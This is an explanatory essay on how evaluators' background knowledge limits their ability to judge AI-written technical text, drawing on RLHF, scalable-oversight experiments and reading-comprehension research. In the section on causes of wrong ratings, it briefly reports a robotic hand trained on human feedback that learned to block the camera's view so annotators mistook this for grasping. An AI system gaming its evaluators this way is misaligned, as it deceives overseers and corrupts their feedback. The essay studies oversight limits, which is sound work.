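# Background knowledge as a limit on human evaluators of AI-written technical text

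## What does judging an AI-written text require?

Companies that build large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, pay people to read and rate what the models write. The companies use the ratings to measure how good a model is and to train it to write text that people rate highly. The people who do this work are evaluators, also called "annotators", "labelers" or "raters" in research papers. Much of the text they rate is about medicine, law, physics or programming, and nobody knows all of these subjects. An evaluator trained in a text's subject is an expert on that text, but may well be a non-expert on the next one.

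The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reprinted a Guardian report by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's AI products. One rater said she usually saw a prompt and two responses, picked the response that fitted the guidelines better, and had to judge whether the responses were true and cited accurate sources. Another received one query on astrophysics and one on mathematics, subjects of which he had "no knowledge", and was told to check the accuracy anyway. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models.

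### How ratings become training

The best-known way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already answer questions. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and evaluators compare them. If more than one evaluator judges the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.

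The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' choices. Its scores stand in for human ratings during the rest of training, which involves far more outputs than people could read. A common recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every output a score r and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

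Two outputs with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and an output that leads by 2 points has a predicted chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

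In this procedure, only the evaluators check whether an answer is true. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model learns from human approval, which can differ from what is good. If most evaluators prefer a false answer, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives that answer the higher score, and training pushes the language model towards it.

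RLHF is no longer the only training that shapes a model's answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in September 2026, sets it beside two other kinds: instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of question and answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. In his account, RLHF largely adds style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Evaluators' knowledge still matters, because a program can compare a final number with an answer key, but a page of medical explanation has no answer key. Bansal's raters had to say whether responses were true.

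### Understanding, checking and weighing

Suppose that a model, asked about a screening test, writes the following.

> The test is 99% accurate: it detects 99% of people who have the disease and clears 99% of people who do not. A positive result therefore means a 99% chance that the patient is ill.

The second sentence is false for any rare disease. Say that 1 person in 1,000 has it, and that 100,000 people take the test. Of the 100 who are ill, the test detects 99. Of the 99,900 who are healthy, it wrongly flags 1%, which is 999 people. That makes 1,098 positive results, and only 99 of them belong to people who are ill. The chance of illness after a positive result is 99/1,098, or about 9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

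P(ill | positive) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

The mistake is to confuse the probability of a positive result given illness with the probability of illness given a positive result. The second probability also depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who have the disease. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of a test with the same 99% accuracy and a base rate of 1 in 100, where a positive result means a 50% chance of illness. The model's figure of 99% would be right only if half of the people tested were ill.

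A reader who does not know about base rates will see no sign of the error in the text. The grammar is clean, the first sentence is true, and the repeated 99% looks consistent. The base rate is missing, but only someone who already knows that the calculation needs it will notice. Physicians also mistake a test's detection rate for the chance of illness, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). It gives the example of mammograms that detect 80% of cancers and clear 90% of healthy women. With a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women with one positive result have cancer. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) explains that counting people instead of multiplying percentages can reduce the error, but an evaluator must first suspect a problem to try this.

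The example also separates three parts of an evaluator's work. One part is understanding the text, which means forming a correct idea of what it claims. Here the evaluator has to know that "accurate" covers two different rates, and that neither is the chance a patient cares about.

Checking a text also requires subject knowledge, both to choose which claims to check and to know what to check them against. A conscientious non-expert would probably look up the 99% accuracy figure, find it in the manufacturer's leaflet, and pass the paragraph. The figure is correct, but the inference that follows it, marked by "therefore", is faulty, and the leaflet doesn't cover that inference.

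Finally, the evaluator has to weigh the text's merits against its faults, often by comparing it with a rival. Anyone can say which of two answers is shorter or friendlier, but judging how serious an error is takes special training. The error here presents a chance of about 9% as near certainty, and might send a healthy person for treatment. If the rival answer gave the correct 9% in a dull paragraph, a non-expert could easily take it for the wrong one, because it sounds absurd that a 99% accurate test is usually mistaken when it finds disease.

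### Three causes of a wrong rating

An evaluator who has never learned about base rates and approves the screening paragraph has a knowledge gap, meaning they lack the background needed to tell whether the text is right.

If the paragraph also included the claim that half of the patients referred to this clinic have the disease, the 99% figure would follow. But a professor of statistics could not say whether the paragraph was right without seeing the clinic's records. This is an access gap, in which the evaluator would understand the evidence but does not have it.

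An evaluator can also get a rating wrong for lack of time. A professor who has the records but must rate forty more paragraphs before lunch may read "99% accurate" and move on without checking. Lapses of attention belong in the same category, because in both cases the same person could have got the rating right with more effort.

Casper and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They list mistakes from limited time, attention or care; mistakes from what they call partial observability, where the evaluator does not see everything relevant; and poor judgement of hard tasks "even given perfect information and extended time". They consider only the last a fundamental limit, one that no improved form of RLHF could fully remove. Their example of partial observability is a robotic hand that researchers trained from flat images to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the object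 and the viewer, because the annotators could not tell this from grasping. Further study would not have helped the annotators, but a second camera might have. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) isolates the access gap in a mathematical analysis by assuming that the evaluator reasons sensibly about whatever is out of view. Even then, the feedback can be insufficient to determine which outcomes the evaluator wants, even if the developer knows exactly what the evaluator could see.

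The category of hard tasks, however, includes more than tasks for which evaluators lack knowledge. Casper and colleagues support the category partly with a 2022 experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries. A deadline can't explain the missed errors, but careless reading could, so the experiment doesn't show that the readers lacked background knowledge.

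One of Bansal's interviewees, a rater at Google's contractor GlobalLogic, was short of time because her limit for reading, fact-checking and rating a response of about 500 words was cut from 30 minutes to 15. GlobalLogic had earlier let raters skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise" in its subject. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report, Google then had GlobalLogic tell raters to stop skipping such prompts, "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note. That instruction openly allows raters to work with gaps in their knowledge, and it depends on their being able to tell which parts they understand.

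Lack of time, missing documents and missing background knowledge can all lead to a wrong rating, and in practice they are hard to separate. An evaluator with too little time to open a document is no better off than one who never received it, and an evaluator with a free week can learn about base rates. A rough test is to give the evaluator every relevant document and a free afternoon. If the rating is still wrong, and an expert with the same documents gets it right, the most likely explanation is that the evaluator lacks background knowledge.

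Knowledge also comes in degrees. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared near-experts, who judged long answers close to their own field, with deep experts, who judged answers within it. On whether an answer was relevant to the question, near-experts agreed with an AI judge 43.3% of the time and deep experts 54.7%. The AI judge could itself be wrong, so these figures do not establish who was right. They do suggest that a specialist in a neighbouring field is an imperfect substitute for a specialist in the field itself.

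### Ratings of taste and ratings of fact

The harm from an evaluator's knowledge gap depends on what the rating is for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) argues that developers ask evaluators to play three different roles, often without saying which. Evaluators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or exercise authority by deciding on the public's behalf how a system should behave. Coyne gives whether a model should sound excited or neutral as an example of a question without a factual answer. He wants evaluators with domain expertise for a factual question such as whether a model has got a medication dosage right.

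An evaluator doesn't need to know pharmacology to report correctly that she prefers a neutral tone, but her approval of a dosage is informative only if she would have been less likely to approve a wrong one. Suppose she accepts 90% of correct answers and has a false positive rate of 80%, meaning that she also accepts 80% of wrong answers. If half of all answers are correct, her approval raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to about 53%. This is the same calculation as for screening, with the evaluator as the test. If she accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, her approval would carry no information, and if she accepted wrong answers more often because they were more persuasive, her approval would be evidence against the answer.

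Adding more evaluators may not make up for missing background knowledge. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter, provided each voter is right more often than wrong. If a common misconception leaves each evaluator with only a 30% chance of picking the true answer, a majority of eleven independent evaluators picks it about 8% of the time. Agreement between evaluators, a standard check on rating quality, would not expose the problem, because with two answers to choose from, two such evaluators agree 58% of the time, as often as two evaluators who are each right 70% of the time.

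Most real ratings mix taste with fact. In its 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI told evaluators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne quotes this and objects that an evaluator cannot tell from it whose standard to apply. The problem is worse when evaluators lack background knowledge. If someone who cannot judge the truth of two answers picks the clearer one, the reward model receives a single preference, with nothing to show that truth played no part in it. Coyne would have developers collect separate ratings for separate qualities and choose different evaluators for each, which would at least limit the effect of missing knowledge to the ratings of fact.

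### Sandwiching

To test whether an aid lets non-experts judge as well as experts, a researcher needs to know the right judgements. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a design for such tests in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The researcher picks a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of a less capable group of people and that of a more capable one. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model. They may use explanations of technical terms, ask the model for simpler justifications, or divide the problem among many people. The experts supply the standard for scoring. Cotra's examples include non-programmers supervising a coding model and people who know very little physics supervising long answers about it. In the discussion under the proposal, she agreed that nothing from the experts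 should enter the training. Otherwise, researchers would learn little from the exercise about a future in which no human expert surpasses the model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified trial at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used published answers instead of live experts, and participants could talk to an unreliable AI assistant but not retrain it. One task used specialist exam questions from a collection called MMLU. The other used questions from a collection called QuALITY and gave participants five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

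| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The people in the two columns were non-experts in different senses. Those who took the exam questions lacked specialist knowledge, and part of their handicap was that they couldn't search the web when working alone. Those who answered questions about the story needed more time but no special knowledge. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested creating non-experts this way, by giving capable people too little time or withholding some facts. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant from each task for doing too well unaided, and described the two as unusually talented at trivia and speed-reading, respectively.

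In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that participants were less likely to be correct when they exchanged more than one turn with the assistant. They suspect that part of the gain came from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, which would raise the score without people checking the AI's answers any better.

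Judging by their notes, participants found answers about the story easier to check than answers to the exam questions. They could ask the assistant for a quotation and search the story for it, so a hurried reader could confirm an answer in seconds. They sometimes accepted false but confident-sounding claims on the exam questions because they knew too little about the subject and had few ways to check.

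## How much does understanding depend on what a reader already knows?

The non-experts who accepted false claims in Bowman and colleagues' exam task could read every word of those claims. Research on reading offers an explanation of how someone can follow each sentence of a text and still not understand what it describes. The theory behind this research covers readers of any age, but most of the studies involve schoolchildren, and many measure what they remember afterwards, so the findings don't apply directly to people who rate AI-written text.

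### From sentences to a situation

In 1988 the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed the construction-integration model, which much later work on comprehension takes as its starting point. Kintsch and Rawson (2005), in *Comprehension*, set out the levels of understanding that it distinguishes. They are easiest to see in a short sentence of the kind an evaluator might meet:

> Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, so a patient on warfarin who starts taking it will need more warfarin.

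A reader first recognises the words and works out the grammar. From these the reader forms propositions, units of meaning that each connect an action or property to the things it concerns. Here they are roughly:

1. INHIBITS (fluconazole, CYP2C9)
2. TAKES (patient, warfarin)
3. STARTS TAKING (patient, fluconazole)
4. NEEDS MORE OF (patient, warfarin)
5. THEREFORE (1, 2 and 3 lead to 4)

The reader also has to link the propositions. Some links are obvious because three of the propositions mention the same patient. Others take a small inference. The reader has to work out that "it" means fluconazole, and someone who thought CYP2C9 was a drug could get this wrong. In a longer text, the reader also groups propositions under topics. The result is the textbase, a mental record of what the sentences say.

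From this textbase alone, a reader who doesn't know what warfarin is can say what fluconazole inhibits, explain what the patient will need and why, and write a faithful summary.

To build a situation model, a mental picture of what the text is about, the reader also needs facts that the text doesn't supply. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and a liver enzyme called CYP2C9 breaks warfarin down. If fluconazole, an antifungal drug, inhibits the enzyme, warfarin builds up in the blood and the patient may bleed. She will need less warfarin, so the sentence is dangerously wrong. The five propositions don't contradict one another, and the fourth conflicts only with facts that the reader must already know.

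Kintsch and Rawson make the same point with a correct passage explaining that the heart's valves open in one direction to let blood through. A reader who cannot recall how the heart's chambers are arranged might repeat the passage by rote and say that it is about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions.

### How knowledge enters

The model's name refers to two phases. During construction, a reader forms propositions and calls up knowledge associated with the words, whether or not it is relevant. During integration, items that fit together strengthen one another and the rest fade. Kintsch simulated this second phase with a grid of numbers, W, which gives the strength of the link between every pair of items, and a list, a, which gives each item's current activation. Each round computes

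a(new) = W × a(old),

then sets negative values to zero and rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. The rounds continue until the list stops changing.

In the sentence "The surgeon replaced the valve", four items are active: *surgeon*, *valve*, and two possible meanings of *valve*, *heart valve* and *pipe valve*. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each item starts at 0.25 and has a link of strength 1 to itself and to every item it fits. The two meanings have a link of −1 to each other, and *surgeon* and *pipe valve* have no link. After five rounds, *heart valve* is at 0.31 and *pipe valve* is at 0.03, and *pipe valve* eventually falls to zero.

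Removing *heart valve* simulates a reader who has never heard that hearts have valves. The same calculation then settles with *pipe valve* at 0.29. The best remaining interpretation takes over, so nothing in the result shows that knowledge is missing.

In everyday reading, people use background knowledge so quickly that they do not notice it. *Rediscovering Knowledge as the Key to Reading* (Willingham and Hirsch, 2026) gives an example from an American reading test for nine- and ten-year-olds. A character says that a rope is wearing out from sun and rain and that "we shall have to get a new one". Grammar alone would allow "a new one" to mean a new sun, but readers never consider that meaning because they know that nobody buys a sun.

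According to Kintsch and Rawson, people reading about an unfamiliar subject have to search deliberately for relevant knowledge, and the search competes for short-term memory, which holds only about four items. A pharmacist reading the warfarin sentence already knows what the enzyme does, but a layperson who looks it up must keep the enzyme, the two drugs and the direction of each effect in mind while deciding whether the "so" is justified.

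### From a missing picture to missing knowledge

*Some context on context* (Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn, 2020) describes a classic demonstration that John Bransford and Marcia Johnson published in 1972. School and college students heard a passage about balloons that might pop, a closed window, a wire that might break and a fellow whose voice would not carry. All the words were ordinary, but the students understood little of it. Others first saw a drawing of a man serenading a woman in a high window, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up to her. They recalled 8 of the passage's 14 ideas on average, while those who heard it once without the drawing recalled 3.6. Seeing the drawing only afterwards did not help, and neither did seeing a drawing of the same objects arranged differently. This suggests that the students had to know how the objects were related while they listened.

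Bransford and Johnson wrote these passages to be obscure. A second one describes washing clothes without mentioning clothes or washing. Their listeners also knew what laundry and serenades were, and lacked only a cue to recall that knowledge, which could be as little as a single drawing. In the terms used for evaluators, this is closer to an access gap than a knowledge gap.

To study a real knowledge gap, James Voss and his colleagues compared adults of equal reading ability who knew much or little about baseball, in experiments published in 1979. The adults listened to an account of half an inning, which is one team's turn at bat. Those who knew much about baseball recalled more, and their recall followed the structure of the game.

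Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, adapted the same account to test whether knowledge or reading ability mattered more. They gave a baseball quiz to all 624 seventh- and eighth-graders at an American school and picked 64 for four groups of 16, which paired good or weak reading with high or low baseball knowledge. Good readers had scored above the 70th percentile on a comprehension test and weak readers below the 30th, and the same cut-offs applied to baseball knowledge. Each pupil read the 625-word text silently in five parts. After each part, the pupil re-enacted the action with wooden players on a model field, then retold it aloud. Later the pupils summarised the whole text and sorted 22 of its sentences by importance. Seven former semi-professional players did the same tasks to provide a standard.

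| Average score | Good readers, high knowledge | Weak readers, high knowledge | Good readers, low knowledge | Weak readers, low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas retold (of 197) | 131.5 | 113.8 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Correct moves on the field (of 40) | 31.4 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Ideas in the summary (of 197) | 35.3 | 30.4 | 14.5 | 12.8 |
| Sentences sorted as the players sorted them (of 16) | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

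Weak readers who knew baseball retold two-thirds more than good readers who did not. Knowledge had a statistically significant effect on every measure. In a combined test of all the measures, reading ability had no significant effect and did not interact significantly with knowledge, so there was no sign that knowledge helped one kind of reader more than the other.

### A threshold

Splitting readers into high- and low-knowledge groups hides what happens in between. *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* (O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini, 2019) examined the whole range of knowledge among 3,534 pupils at American high schools. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, pupils first identified which of 44 words related to ecosystems and answered factual questions on the subject. They then read several texts about ecosystems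 and completed 34 comprehension items, in which they had to summarise, apply what they had read, and recognise opinions and incorrect information.

The researchers fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, which they estimated from the data at a knowledge score of about 59%. Pupils' comprehension rose only slightly with knowledge below that score (a slope of 0.18) but steeply above it (0.81).

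Scores may be flat below the threshold because a few scattered facts are of little use until there are enough of them to connect. They may also be flat because pupils who understood almost nothing were guessing, which produces similar scores whatever a pupil knows. The 59% threshold also represents less knowledge than it suggests, since someone guessing would get about half of the word list right. Basic words such as "habitat" and "species" best predicted which side of the threshold a pupil fell on, while "bioremediation" and "fauna" predicted less. O'Reilly and his colleagues tested only one subject and planned to look for thresholds in others. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an evaluator who knows a little pharmacology may be hardly better placed than one who knows none.

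### Whom clearer writing helps

A writer can supply some of the knowledge a reader lacks. Researchers call a text coherent if readers can easily connect each sentence to the next and see how the parts serve the whole. To make a text more coherent, researchers replace pronouns with names, define terms, add words such as "because", insert headings and state background that the original left out.

In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996), McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues gave junior high school students one of four versions of a science text, which varied independently in how well neighbouring sentences connected and how coherent the text was as a whole. Students who knew little about the subject did better with a coherent text, while those who knew a lot did better with a minimally coherent one. The researchers' explanation was that gaps in the text forced knowledgeable students to work out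 the missing connections themselves, which tied the new material to what they already knew.

The extra mental work of reading a gappy text helped mainly on questions that required inference or problem-solving and on a task of sorting key words, all of which depended on the situation model. Free recall and questions about what the text had stated mostly measured the textbase.

Later findings are less consistent. In *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006) reviewed this line of work and found three patterns on tests of the situation model. In some comparisons, coherence made no difference. In others, a less coherent text helped knowledgeable readers and either had no effect on the rest or harmed their comprehension. In *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, McNamara, Ozuru and Floyd (2011) tested 65 children on stories and science texts.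 Knowledge affected comprehension more for the science texts, but knowledgeable children benefited from a less coherent version only when reading stories. The researchers had expected this, because even the best-informed nine-year-olds know too little science to fill the gaps. They also concluded that adding connecting words without further explanation was unlikely to help young readers enough with difficult texts.

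The finding that added explanations help readers who know little is the more relevant one for evaluators, and the warfarin sentence shows both the value and the limit of that help. If the writer had described CYP2C9 as "the liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin", a careful layperson could work out that the patient needs less of the drug. If the writer had instead called it "the liver enzyme that activates warfarin", the sentence would be just as coherent and its conclusion would now follow, but the added explanation would be false. McNamara and her colleagues wrote their additions to be correct, whereas an evaluator has no assurance that an AI's explanation is correct.

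### Does knowledge dominate?

In their baseball study, Recht and Leslie argued that knowledge can make up for weak readers' low ability. Advocates of teaching more history and science in primary school often cite the study, and it has drawn a corresponding amount of criticism.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn consider Recht and Leslie's study fatally flawed as a comparison of knowledge with reading skill. Recht and Leslie had excluded pupils with very poor vocabulary, so that nobody would stumble over the words, and this removed the weakest readers. In Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn's view, the selection failed to produce groups that differed in reading skill. With 16 pupils in a group, the study could also detect only large effects. They argue that the absence of a significant effect of reading ability is therefore not evidence that reading ability did not matter.

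The warning about null results is right, but the last claim goes too far. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn rely partly on the overlap between the groups' standard deviations, which describe how much individual pupils varied and are a poor guide to whether two averages differ. Recht and Leslie did not publish separate tests of reading ability, but anyone can calculate them from the published averages and error variances. In the retelling, good readers were ahead by an average of 18.85 ideas, so

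F = 18.85² × 16 / 791.5 ≈ 7.2.

The figure for moves on the field is about 9.6, above the usual significance threshold of about 4.0. The same formula reproduces the published value of 83.45 for the effect of knowledge on retelling. These figures fall short of proof, because running many separate tests makes false positives more likely, which is why a combined test is done first. They suggest that better readers remembered more, but that the study was too small to establish it. The gap due to knowledge, about 64 ideas, was still more than three times as large as the gap between better and weaker readers.

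In *Prior Knowledge, Or He Isn't Going to Pick on the Baseball Study* (2020), the reading researcher Timothy Shanahan considers it settled that readers use knowledge to understand text. But he objects to basing a policy on a single experiment that used one specially written passage and that nobody had repeated in more than 30 years. He adds that he and his wife had been reading classic works of physics and economics without the proper background, and had made sense of them.

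The education journalist Natalie Wexler replied to Shanahan in *Clearing Up Misconceptions About "the Baseball Study"*. She cites a count by other critics, Dan Reynolds and Courtney Hattan, who found 19 baseball studies between 1978 and 2018. The count doesn't settle the matter, because Shanahan had asked for studies that compared the effects of reading ability and knowledge, and a study can measure baseball knowledge without doing that. Daniel Willingham replied more directly in a comment under Shanahan's post. He agreed that there had been no exact replication but named other laboratories that had compared general ability with knowledge. Wexler is more persuasive about the physics books. Shanahan and his wife both have doctorates and the general academic knowledge that comes with them, and nobody tested how much of the physics they had understood.

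Reynolds and Hattan also argue that baseball passages require trivia and jargon, such as knowing that "a can of corn" is a fly ball to the outfield, whereas schoolbooks usually explain their terms. Wexler answers that a text on molecular biology is just as opaque to outsiders. Neither side may have the stronger case on school policy, but the texts that evaluators struggle with are much more like Wexler's molecular biology example than like a schoolbook.

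Broader evidence supports a large role for knowledge, but not a dominant one. Willingham and Hirsch cite a study of high school students in which reading scores and scores on tests of broad knowledge correlated at 0.68 after controlling for IQ. Differences in one score therefore account for a little under half of the differences in the other. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, since people who read well presumably also learn more from what they read. Willingham and Hirsch also report a Colorado study that gives better evidence on cause. It compared children who won and lost lotteries for places at schools with a knowledge-rich curriculum, and found a reading gain of about 16 percentile points. Those schools may have differed in other ways too, and Willingham and Hirsch caution against relying on a single study. They conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for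 being a competent general reader.

Mullins, another advocate of teaching knowledge, concedes more. In *Don't reconsider. The relationship between content knowledge and comprehension stands*, Mullins writes that correlational studies overwhelmingly show that both knowledge and reading skill contribute to comprehension, and calls the baseball study an outlier in this respect.

*The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension* (Smith, Snow and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of primary school children and also found mixed results. The effect of knowledge depended on the text, how detailed a situation model the task required, and whether readers held misconceptions. Knowledge partly compensated for weak reading skills. Smith and colleagues also note that children who know a subject well can still fail to understand texts about it for other reasons, including trouble selecting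 the relevant part of what they know.

Learning and the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading* describes how the same researchers then tested the effect of teaching children the relevant knowledge first, in a 2026 experiment with 73 Year 2 pupils at one school in Victoria, Australia. Over eight weeks, teachers taught topics such as fossil fuels and Nelson Mandela and tested the pupils on each. The pupils then read a related passage and answered questions, some of which required combining the passage with the lessons. For two topics, they read the passage four weeks after the lessons.

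Teaching helped both stronger and weaker readers to draw correct inferences, according to EducationHQ, but stronger readers still did better on almost everything. They also knew more after the same lessons, and their scores did not fall significantly over the four-week delay, while weaker readers' scores did. Pupils could not always draw on what they had once learned when they read. The researchers did not test what pupils knew beforehand, so the stronger readers may have started with an advantage. They also acknowledge that poor reading may hinder learning, or difficulty in learning may produce poor readers.

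Together, these studies suggest that when a text leaves a lot unsaid and readers can understand its words, differences in relevant knowledge can outweigh large differences in general reading ability, though reading ability still matters.

### From pupils who recall to adults who judge

Background knowledge also affects how well adults understand. Voss's listeners were adults, and so were some of Bransford and Johnson's. Paid raters presumably read fluently, so differences in basic reading skill should matter less among them than among schoolchildren, and differences in knowledge should matter more. None of these experiments tested that prediction directly.

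Long and colleagues report an earlier study in which university students read a story set in the world of *Star Trek*, the television series, and then had to pick out its sentences from a mixture of old and new ones. Students who knew little about the series recognised as many sentences as those who knew a lot. However, the knowledgeable students more often had a vivid recollection of reading the sentence, which the researchers take as a sign of a richer situation model. An employer who checked that raters had read a text by asking what it said would therefore probably find no difference between experts and non-experts.

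The size of the recall effects can't be applied directly to evaluators, because Recht and Leslie's pupils had to reproduce the game from memory, whereas an evaluator can reread the answer and often look things up. The gap between 131.5 and 68.4 ideas would presumably be smaller if both groups could consult the text.

Knowledge had its weakest effect on the sentence-sorting task, the only one that asked pupils for a judgement. It made a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations there, compared with 2.3 on the retelling. But scores were low in both groups. Sorting the 16 sentences at random into high, medium and low importance would match the former players' ratings on about 5.3 of them. Pupils who didn't know baseball matched about 6.3, and those who did matched 7.6. Knowing baseball well enough to follow a game was evidently not enough to judge an account of one as former players would.

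An experiment by Diana Dee-Lucas and Jill Larkin, which Kintsch and Rawson summarise, is a closer parallel to rating. Adults read physics texts and rated how important each sentence was. Some readers saw the same content as a definition and others saw it as a plain fact. People who had taken two or three undergraduate physics courses rated it as more important when it looked like a definition. People with graduate training gave it the same rating in either form, presumably because they could judge the content itself. The less advanced readers' rule that definitions matter is sensible, but it made their ratings depend on something a writer can change without changing the substance. If evaluators do the same with AI-written text, training on their ratings will reward how the content is presented.

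What readers think they know can also mislead them. *Learning New Information from Text* describes an experiment in which both average and poor readers found it easier to learn something new than to correct a mistaken belief. When the text contradicted what they believed, they kept using the belief to answer questions. An evaluator who does the same could mark down a true answer because it conflicts with a misconception. Keeping a belief helps when the belief is right and the text is wrong, as when a pharmacist reads an incorrect claim that a patient needs more warfarin.

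The greatest difference between the two settings is that the pupils were meant to learn from their texts, whereas an evaluator has to decide whether a text is true. The experimenters took the passages as given and scored readers on how well they understood them. O'Reilly and his colleagues came nearest to an evaluator's task, since some of their questions asked pupils to recognise incorrect information, but the published slopes are for comprehension as a whole. A reader can form a good situation model of a text without knowing whether the text is true. For example, someone who reads that a positive result on a 99% accurate test means a 99% chance of illness can clearly picture a patient who is almost certainly ill. That picture matches the text perfectly, but how well she understood the text is a separate matter from whether she would suspect that something was missing.

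## Do readers notice when they have not understood?

An evaluator who realises that she hasn't understood a text can say so and leave the rating to someone else, but if she doesn't realise it, she submits a wrong rating that looks like all her others.

Letting evaluators decline to rate a pair of answers helps only to the extent that they can tell when they have not understood. Suppose an evaluator compares 100 pairs. She understands 60 of them and picks the better answer in 54. She lacks the background for the other 40, where the false answer is often more persuasive, and picks the better answer in only 16. If she rates every pair, 70% of her choices are right. If she declines the 40 pairs she doesn't understand, 54 of the remaining 60 choices are right, or 90%. But if she can't tell which pairs those are and declines 40 at random, her accuracy stays at about 70% and the developer loses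 40 ratings.

### Missed contradictions

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, tested whether 94 psychology students noticed when they had not understood a text. Each student read three short texts, on the Black Death, inflation and political media. Two of the three ended with a pair of neighbouring sentences that contradicted each other. One text reported that voters' opinions were changing erratically and then explained why they were stable. The experimenters told the students to search for contradictions and showed them two in a practice text. Students read at their own pace, then rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4.

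Half the students read only the final paragraph, while the rest read two introductory paragraphs first. The researchers also varied the grammar of the contradictions. Some referred back to something the reader supposedly knew already ("this stability"), and others were presented as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

| Text | Missed the contradiction (of 47) | Missed it and felt they understood (of 47) |
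|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, refers back | 5 | 3 |
| One paragraph, new conclusion | 15 | 7 |
| Three paragraphs, refers back | 17 | 11 |
| Three paragraphs, new conclusion | 29 | 24 |

The students' ratings were a poor guide to whether they had missed a contradiction. Across all four conditions, students missed 35% of the contradictions. Excluding every case with a rating of 1 or 2 would have lowered that share only to 32%. This test is slightly unfair to the ratings, since a student who has found a contradiction may reasonably say that the text is hard to understand.

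To explain the misplaced confidence, Glenberg and colleagues propose that readers assume they are following a text until something signals a problem. The signal could be an unfamiliar technical term, or a phrase like "this stability" that sends the reader back to look for a stability the text never mentioned. A new conclusion doesn't prompt a search, so the reader adds it to what came before. This explanation fits the earlier examples well, though the experiment didn't test it directly. Most laypeople would notice that they don't know the term "CYP2C9". But the paragraph about the screening test contains no unfamiliar words, and it presents its false claim as a new conclusion after "therefore".

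Readers can also resolve a conflict in a text without realizing it. In a later experiment, reported in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, people who had missed a contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or explained the conflict away. The researchers reproduced these results with Kintsch's construction-integration model by assuming that such readers give too much weight to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs.

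All of these contradictions were within the text, so readers needed little outside knowledge to find them. An error that conflicts only with a fact the reader has never learned should be harder to notice.

### Predicting one's own test score

In most research on self-judged comprehension, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. The researchers correlate each person's predictions with that person's scores. A correlation of 1 means that she knows exactly which texts she understood best, and 0 means that her predictions are no guide. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.26.

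Many studies use a version of this measure called gamma, which has a simple interpretation. Take every pair of texts for which a reader gave different predictions and got different scores. If C is the number of pairs in which she scored higher on the text she felt surer of, and D is the number in which she scored lower on it, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D).

*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that the correlation between readers' confidence in their understanding and their test scores averages around 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.27, when a reader feels surer of one text than another, she understood it better about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because short tests measure comprehension imprecisely. These readers were also predicting what they could answer later, whereas an evaluator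 can keep the text in front of her.

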